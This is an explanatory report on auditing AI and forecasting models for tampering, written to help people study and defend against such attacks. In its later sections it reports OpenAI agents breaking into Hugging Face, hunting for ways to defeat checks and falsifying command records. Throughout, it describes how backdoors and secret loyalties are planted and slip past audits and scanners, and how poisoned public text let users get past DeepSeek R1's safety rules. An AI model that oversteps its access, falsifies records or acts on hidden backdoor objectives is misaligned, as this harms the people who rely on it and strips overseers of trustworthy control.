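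Suppose somebody poisons the electricity consultancy's training data so that its model learns to forecast a collapse in demand whenever the last four readings follow a particular zigzag. That zigzag almost never occurs naturally, so the model still does well in accuracy tests. Anyone who knows the pattern and can falsify four readings can produce a false forecast on a day they choose. Researchers call the pattern that sets off a backdoor its trigger.

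Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, planted backdoors of this kind in models that forecast several related series at once, such as traffic at different points on a road network. They altered 30% of the series at 3% of the time points in the training data. On one traffic dataset, three poisoned models had an average error of 18.2 on normal data, compared with 17.3 for clean models. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned models' forecasts differed from the attacker's chosen pattern by 17.5 on average, so they followed that pattern about as closely as they normally followed real traffic.

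A rise in error from 17.3 to 18.2 would hardly make an auditor suspicious, and on two other datasets the poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors over the poisoned training data. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.65, little better than guessing.

Those forecasts reached only 12 steps ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to 720 steps, or a month of hourly data, and the average error on normal inputs rose by only 0.7%. Its attacker has more power because it trains the model for the customer.

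Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the customer could remove the backdoor by retraining the delivered model on clean data. On three datasets, retraining with 5% of the original training data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect. Using half of the data removed 86% to 95%, but this repeats much of the training the customer paid someone else to do. Error on normal inputs stayed close to a clean model's throughout, so the customer could not tell from accuracy whether the backdoor was gone.

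### Searching 45 spacecraft models

In the summer of 2025 the European Space Agency held a public contest to find triggers in forecasting models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 217 teams searched 45 models that predict readings from a spacecraft. The organisers had made all 45 by retraining one clean model, 44 of them with a different trigger each and the last on clean data as a control.

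Comparing hashes would not have helped, because the control's hash would have differed from the original's just as the others did.

When one of the 44 models saw its trigger, it repeated the same pattern in its forecast. If f is the model, x is a normal input and T is the trigger, then

f(x + T) ≈ f(x) + T

A team could therefore guess a pattern, add it to a normal input and see how the forecast changed. A wrong guess usually caused a change that was weak or had a different shape. The winner started from 35 simple shapes, adjusted the best one, and then repeatedly replaced the guess with the change it had caused in the forecast. A blank guess also matches the change it causes, because both are zero, so the search had to reward a large change as well as a close match.

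The organisers scored each answer by its average error as a share of the trigger's range. Answering "no trigger" for every model scored 0.173, and half of the teams did no better. The organisers' own method scored 0.150. The winner's method scored 0.044, which was accurate enough to show the shape of nearly every trigger. The winning program took about 13 hours, or 17 minutes per model.

The contest was a weak test of false alarms because only one model, the control, was clean. The top three teams all recognised that it had no trigger, but the second-placed team entered that answer by hand after its program failed to settle on a pattern. Even a method that falsely flags 95% of clean models would have a 5% chance of getting the control right.

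The teams also had the clean original model, and they knew the trigger's length and that the forecast would repeat the trigger. A real auditor may lack this help. In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the false forecast need not resemble the trigger, so the equation above would not hold. Kotowski and colleagues suggest using such backdoors in future contests.

Entrants in earlier contests mostly had the easier task of determining whether a model had a backdoor at all. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran the largest series. It set 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024, covering 18 types of model from image classifiers to language models, but none involved time-series forecasting.

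### Questioning a model about its loyalty

Planted behaviour in a language model can be much more flexible than a fixed response to a trigger. For example, a model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, and may use different words each time.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran an auditing game in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others, given different levels of access, tried to discover them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into parts that people can often interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

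Lamerton and Roger then tested how much auditors could discover with black-box access alone. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions, in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

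The auditors used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer to see if it would continue with a confession. They collected 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew which kind of user triggered it. Each result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but every technique failed on every model.

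Knowing the politician's name helped a little, and the best result, 17%, came from asking the middle-sized model direct questions. Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own test conversations, could not reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones even when given the name.

When Petri had both the name and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor who looked only at the loyal version would have correctly suspected a hidden loyalty, but based on answers the model already gave without that training.

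The remedy is to ask the same questions about other politicians. In one comparison on the middle-sized model, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, while between 4% and 8% showed loyalty to each of four others. Such a comparison could help an auditor who has a tip from a whistleblower. An auditor without a tip who tried 100 politicians with 100 possible conditions would need 200,000 conversations, at 20 per combination.

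### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on datasets with a smaller share of poisoned conversations. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant and added more harmless conversations, so the experiment tests whether poison is harder to find in a larger dataset, not whether a smaller amount would still work. An AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated how worrying each of 100 random conversations from each dataset was, on a scale of 1 to 5.

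| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appears when the condition holds | Best black-box result, knowing the name | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 reply in 30 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 reply in 30 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | None in 30 | 1 of 3 |

Reading the data worked much better than questioning the model, and the monitor did not need the politician's name. In each dataset, at least one of the few conversations it rated 5 was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation.

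The monitor's flags became less reliable, apparently because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, though the counts are tiny. The three samples of 100 should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. It was about as good at recognising poison in all three datasets. But it also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, so false alarms made up a larger share of its flags as poison became rarer.

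At the scale of a real training run, a monitor that checks for poisoned documents can raise far more false flags than correct ones. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites research showing that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were among 10 million documents, a monitor that caught 40% of poisoned documents and flagged 2% of harmless ones would produce 100 correct flags and about 200,000 false ones.

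The poisoned conversations in this study were also easy to recognise, because they openly encouraged extreme acts. But Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack whose poisoned data looked harmless even to an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked. A loyalty needs more data than a simple backdoor, which gives the auditor more to find. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a model a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 conversations to teach it the loyalty.

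### Microsoft's scanner

An auditor who has a model's parameters but not its training data can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that checks for three such signs in open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download.

One sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger words draw attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. They also make the reply nearly certain, whereas a poem written on request could normally open in many ways.

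Backdoored models also tend to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. If the auditor enters the special markers that normally frame a conversation, the model may repeat fragments of that data, sometimes including the trigger.

The remaining sign is that part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which makes the search much shorter. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10³⁰ possible triggers, but if any one token in the trigger can set off the backdoor alone, an auditor can find one that works by testing at most 100,000 single tokens.

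The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against the three signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no further training and no information about what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

Microsoft says the scanner is effective and has a low false-alarm rate, but its announcement gives no figure for either. An auditor would need both figures before scanning a public library of models, where backdoors may be so rare that most flagged models are false alarms.

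The scanner cannot examine models that customers can reach only through a provider's service. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers for open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted has neither a fixed trigger phrase nor a fixed reply, so it would probably be hard for the scanner to detect. Microsoft tested only language models, and a forecasting model that outputs numbers has no memorised text to extract.

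### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, in some cases even with full access to the model. In their example, a bank pays another company to train its loan model. The company could then secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

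Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

P(D flags h̃) − P(D flags h) ≈ 0

The test is no more likely to flag a tampered model than a clean one. Any difference must be too small for anyone to exploit. "Efficient" here means the running time stays practical as the model grows.

The theorem has a black-box and a white-box version. The black-box version applies to any model and assumes that digital signatures are secure. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. Without the key, an auditor with black-box access cannot in practice find even one input on which the two models differ. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, an auditor who sent a billion inputs a second for a billion years would have less than a one-in-a-trillion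 chance of finding one. Seeing a few inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. The black-box guarantee does not cover an auditor who can read the parameters.

The white-box version covers an auditor who sees the parameters, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple models, one based on random Fourier features (randomly chosen waves) and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the ordinary training program on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the Fourier model, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the neural network, it involves finding a hidden cluster in a random network of nodes.

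This result means that passing a test, even one with full access to the model, cannot in general prove that a model has no backdoor. It does not prove that auditors cannot find backdoors in today's large models, because the white-box version does not cover those models. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the auditor could supply the random numbers for training and have the trainer prove that it used them. This works when the trainer only provides computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer also designs the model.

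An attacker who can only poison data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule the model can learn only from training examples labelled to show which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from 5,000 labelled examples, an auditor with 5,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails because the model can't learn it.

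Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the auditor's success rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the auditor needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that do not, and before an incident there may be no examples that trigger it. The proof also does not cover someone who edits the parameters directly or tampers with the random numbers.

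### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 theorem, shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model should triple its input and does, except at 20, where a backdoor makes it answer 0. To get the correct answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks about 27 and 7 instead. The model answers 81 and 21, and the difference is 60, the correct answer.

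The user does not need to know where the backdoor is, because the attacker cannot predict which random questions the user will ask. If the model is wrong on 10% of inputs, each pair of questions gives the right answer at least 80% of the time. The user can ask 15 independent pairs and take the most common answer, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

The actual methods also handle noise and inputs with many variables, and need only black-box access. They work when the true relationship between inputs and outcomes is close to a linear or polynomial function, and one of them works for some yes-or-no problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can describe. An attacker cannot break this condition by tampering with the model, because it depends only on the true relationship, but it excludes many forecasting problems. The effect of temperature on electricity demand might be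 close enough to a polynomial, but the weather over a whole continent is surely not. The methods are also worthwhile only if they take less work than training a new model.

This can protect customers from a backdoor but cannot show whether somebody planted one, so it does only part of what an integrity audit needs.

### Guarding the pipeline

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers should put much more effort into preventing tampering, because they may not be able to find it afterwards. They consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover backdoors and expect determined attackers to get past data filters. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker needs to publish 1,000 times as many, or 250,000. At 1,150 tokens each, those documents would make up only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

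This calculation considers only how many documents the filter removes. A developer who saw that it had removed 249,750 similar documents would also know that someone was attacking, and could look for their source and for the 250 the filter had missed. An attack is therefore harder to hide than the calculation suggests, unless the filter also removes so much harmless text that nobody looks at what it caught.

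To protect the pipeline, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to the training data or any new model release. They also want logs that staff can't alter, regular comparisons of the running model's hash with the approved one, and planted test samples to check that the data filters still work. They admit that these measures slow development and that senior executives can often override them. Because no single defence is enough, they also favour testing models and monitoring them in use.

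Guarding a company's own systems does not protect the public data it collects. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, without needing to break into anything, put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules with the planted text.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct edits to parameters, because random damage causes a sudden drop in performance that developers would notice. Their view seems too optimistic about targeted edits. The changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, and many of the affected funds made more money than expected.

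Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, gives reasons for more optimism about detection. A defender can choose tests after the attacker has finished, and can use more computing power than the attacker. A defender with a tamper-proof record of all the training data can also search it for anything suspicious. One untested idea is for the defender to plant several secret passwords of its own, then train the model not to respond to them, which might also stop it from responding to the attacker's.

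These advantages shrink quickly if the pipeline is insecure. The attacker is in a much stronger position if the defender lacks a complete record of the training data. An attacker who can practise against the defender's tests may learn to pass them. Someone who can swap the model after the audit doesn't need to poison any data, because they can train a disloyal model separately. The author suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps.

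The January 2026 note also included a guess that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. That may be true of a loyalty that influences everything a model does, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a narrow one four months later.

An outside auditor has even less of an advantage, because a provider that retrains its model the week after the audit has moved last.

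## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

An auditor who detects tampering may still not report it if the provider chose them, pays them and can replace them next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that changed who picked the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

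### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Under the usual system, the factory chooses and pays a certified audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. A firm cannot audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

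The prices suggested that many auditors were skipping the work. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000.

The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements. For smoke and dust particles, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The repeat readings showed that auditors had made up many of the numbers. The bunching just below the limit would not have shown this by itself, since a factory may clean up just enough to comply.

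### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. If an auditor invented readings on ten visits, and each visit had an independent 20% chance of a repeat, the chance of at least one repeat would be 89%.
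- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual system, audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings did. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' smoke and dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

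The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories had a large effect on the result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

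The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened a factory with closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The factories that cleaned up were the ones with the most to lose from an honest report. Similarly, an honest model audit will change little if nobody acts on it.

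In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat readings, because every factory under the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues make a plausible economic argument, which the experiment did not test, that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win customers without random assignment.

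Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling under the new system, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump under the usual system. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

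The design rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one.

The bonus formula averaged overstatements and understatements together, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could still get a perfect score. A version for model audits should avoid this weakness.

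### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many critics blamed this arrangement for the high ratings of mortgage securities that later failed.

Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. The rise occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected a higher fee or the bond was of lower quality. A general change in S&P's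 standards would not easily explain that pattern.

But a higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that issuers share more private information with an agency they pay. It finds that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers.

Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that credit rating agencies in India gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought other services from them. These issuers defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so better information cannot explain all of the higher ratings. The defaults suggest that the extra business made the agencies more lenient.

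An agency's owners can also bias its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's was more generous than S&P to companies in which Moody's own two largest shareholders had invested. Both agencies charged issuers by then, so the fee does not explain the difference. Returning to investor-paid ratings could just change the direction of the bias. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave a company a higher rating when an important client of the agency had invested in it, and a lower one when the client was betting against it.

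The fee therefore looks like a cause of lenient ratings, but not the only one. Customers who pay for a model audit can be biased too. A power trader who lost money on the electricity forecasts might hope the auditor finds tampering. A central pool avoids both problems, but its auditors would need a legal right to information that a provider might willingly share with a firm it had hired.

### From factories to models

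Repeat checks would work even better for some model audits than they did for pollution. Two honest auditors can get different readings at a factory because its emissions change from day to day, but two auditors who hash the same parameter file must get the same result. A central pool could pay a second auditor to repeat a random fifth of the hash comparisons and replays at little cost.

A search for backdoors is much harder to check this way, because two honest auditors can easily disagree and a second search that also finds nothing proves little. The pool could give auditors some models whose condition it already knows, as the organisers of the spacecraft contest did. It could mix clean models with secretly altered ones and pay auditors for classifying both correctly. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer makes random changes and checks whether the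 inspector reports them.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered than the trial needed, and the flat fee was only about $900. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The investigators had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for more capacity, and their limit eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Central funding would not make an auditor fully independent if the provider still controlled the computers.

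A trading firm would also object to a randomly chosen auditor who works for its rivals. The pool's administrator could exclude auditors with such conflicts and draw from the rest, though in a small field that might leave only one or two. The administrator could also assign auditors for several years, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses that take a long time to learn.

Providers may notice if auditors are scarce. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that sees no audits for a while and concludes that the inspector cannot carry them out. The firm may then break the rules even though the inspector is working as hard as possible. Automated monitoring does not necessarily solve this. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses another theoretical model to show that it can create a backlog instead of deterring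 violations when people have to review what the software flags. The false-alarm rate then matters as much as the power to detect violations.

### More audits, better hiding

Even with plenty of auditors, auditing more often can lead those who still break the rules to put more effort into concealment. Gans and Holden (2026) find this effect in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, which models random audits of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own and may be able to hide what it did. More auditing also deters some violations in their model, and they note that the same mechanisms apply to people.

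Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modeller who secretly alters a live model must pay a $100,000 fine if an audit finds the evidence. An audit always finds the evidence unless the modeller puts $10,000 worth of effort into hiding it, which cuts the chance of detection to 20%.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost of cheating openly | Expected cost of cheating and hiding it | Chance of catching a cheat who picks the cheaper option |
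|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $12,000 | 10% |
| 40% | $40,000 | $18,000 | 8% |

A modeller who would gain $15,000 by cheating does so when the chance of an audit is 10% but not when it is 40%. One who would gain $50,000 cheats at both rates but hides the evidence at the higher one. At that rate, auditors do four times as much work and are slightly less likely to catch this second modeller. A drop in the number of cheats caught could mean that fewer people are cheating, that they are hiding it better, or both.

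To deter someone who gains G from cheating and can hide it at a cost of c, the chance of an audit must be at least

a = (G − c) / (qF)

where q is the chance that an audit finds the hidden evidence and F is the fine. For the modeller who gains $50,000, this gives 40,000 / 20,000, or 200%, which is impossible. A fine of $1 million would bring it down to 20%. But if hiding destroys all the evidence, q is zero, and no fine or number of audits is enough.

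Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance what the auditor will check, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. A provider can set an AI agent's penalty at any size, because it is only a number used in training. Employees cannot pay more than they own, so surviving evidence matters even more when they are the suspects.

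They apply these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it. Some worked out how to falsify a record of their commands to show actions they had not taken. OpenAI's grading program did not check how the agents obtained their answers. The evidence of the main violation survived, but the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, so on tasks they could not solve honestly, cheating was never worse than stopping. This is a theoretical account of one incident, written afterwards, and it assumes that agents correctly judge their chances of being caught.

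Model auditors could have one advantage over the auditors in Gujarat, who arranged their visits in advance. A factory could run its filters just for the day of the visit, and the auditor could not test the previous week's waste water because it had already been discharged into the river. With an append-only log kept outside the firm, a model auditor could still see which parameters a model used the week before.

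## Who audits models today: bank validators and AI laboratories' outside assessors

The most established model audits today are in American banks, where employees who did not build a model test it before the bank relies on it. The newest are at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which began letting outside researchers work on their premises in late 2026. Both kinds of audit differ greatly from the new system in Gujarat. In each, the organisation that owns the model picks the people who check it, and finding tampering is not their main job.

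### What bank validators look for

In April 2011, US regulators issued SR 11-7, a letter on how banks should check their models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. These reviewers, called validators, were supposed to be independent of the developers. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the letter dealt in detail with validators' reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers.

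SR 11-7 also called for banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change for later audit. Two Sigma had roughly this protection for its code but not for its parameters, so a bank that followed the guidance literally could have left its parameters unprotected too.

On 17 April 2026 three bank regulators replaced the letter with a shorter one, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three main parts of validation. Validators assess whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers, products and markets change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it in restricted ways before validation is complete.

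Validators should still be independent enough to be objective, but the regulators now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick sees this as a notable retreat from the 2011 position. Orrick also lists code verification among the topics that the new guidance no longer discusses in detail. SR 26-2 does not mention tampering or unauthorised changes.

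A validator who follows the guidance might still find some tampering. One of the suggested checks is to benchmark a model against others, and a comparison between models reportedly raised suspicion at Two Sigma. Comparing outputs with outcomes is much less likely to help. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans a year and 3% of borrowers default, so it expects 300 defaults, give or take about 17 by chance. An employee secretly alters the model to approve 20 acquaintances it would otherwise have refused, and half of them default. That adds about nine defaults, too few to distinguish from chance. A nightly hash comparison would flag the altered file the next morning.

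Banks could add that comparison with little work. The guidance describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice, and a bank could store the hash of each approved model's files there. But nothing in the guidance would prompt a bank to do so.

Models bought from vendors are harder to check, because the vendor may keep the code, data and methods secret. The guidance still expects the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and to keep checking the model's accuracy. Like a reseller's customer, the bank would not learn from accuracy checks that the vendor had switched to a different model of similar quality.

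The regulators also excluded generative AI, including the language models for which substitution is best documented. They called it "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to rely on their general risk controls. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, so a bank that let one employee rewrite its live lending models could face action, though perhaps only after the losses appeared.

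There is a reasonable case for the lighter rules. Banks complained that examiners applied the 2011 letter more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks, and time spent documenting trivial models leaves validators less for important ones. But hashing a file takes so little effort that it would have been an easy requirement to keep for everyone.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. The comparison is generous to the AI companies, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke its evaluators' authority at any time.

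Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained, but it can require redactions.

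Amodei said that redactions would cover proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, and that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, was unconvinced and expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

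METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

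METR also published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers had to take many of METR's reasons for this view on trust.

Redaction should be a smaller problem for integrity audits. An auditor can report that the hash of the running model matched the approved one on 212 of 214 nights without disclosing anything a competitor could use.

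### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
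| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), with a later test of its monitoring planned | Free to set its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, no published results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

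These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read the reasoning those models write before answering, and review selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

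Transluce also negotiated some useful protections. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has a similar right to explain the limits on its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, used it to complain publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the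 limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, but they know about the dispute because Apollo was free to talk about it.

OpenAI can also request a delay before publication, and its principles for assessors include time to fix findings first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when publishing a weakness would help attackers, but it is less suitable when the provider has done the tampering, because the provider could use the time to alter evidence while customers keep relying on the model.

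Assessors could guard against undisclosed edits during a delay by committing to their report before the company reads it. They would add a random string to each paragraph, hash the result and publish the list of hashes. When the redacted version came out, readers could check that every remaining paragraph was the original. The hashes of the redacted paragraphs would still be public, and a court could later demand the paragraph that matched each one.

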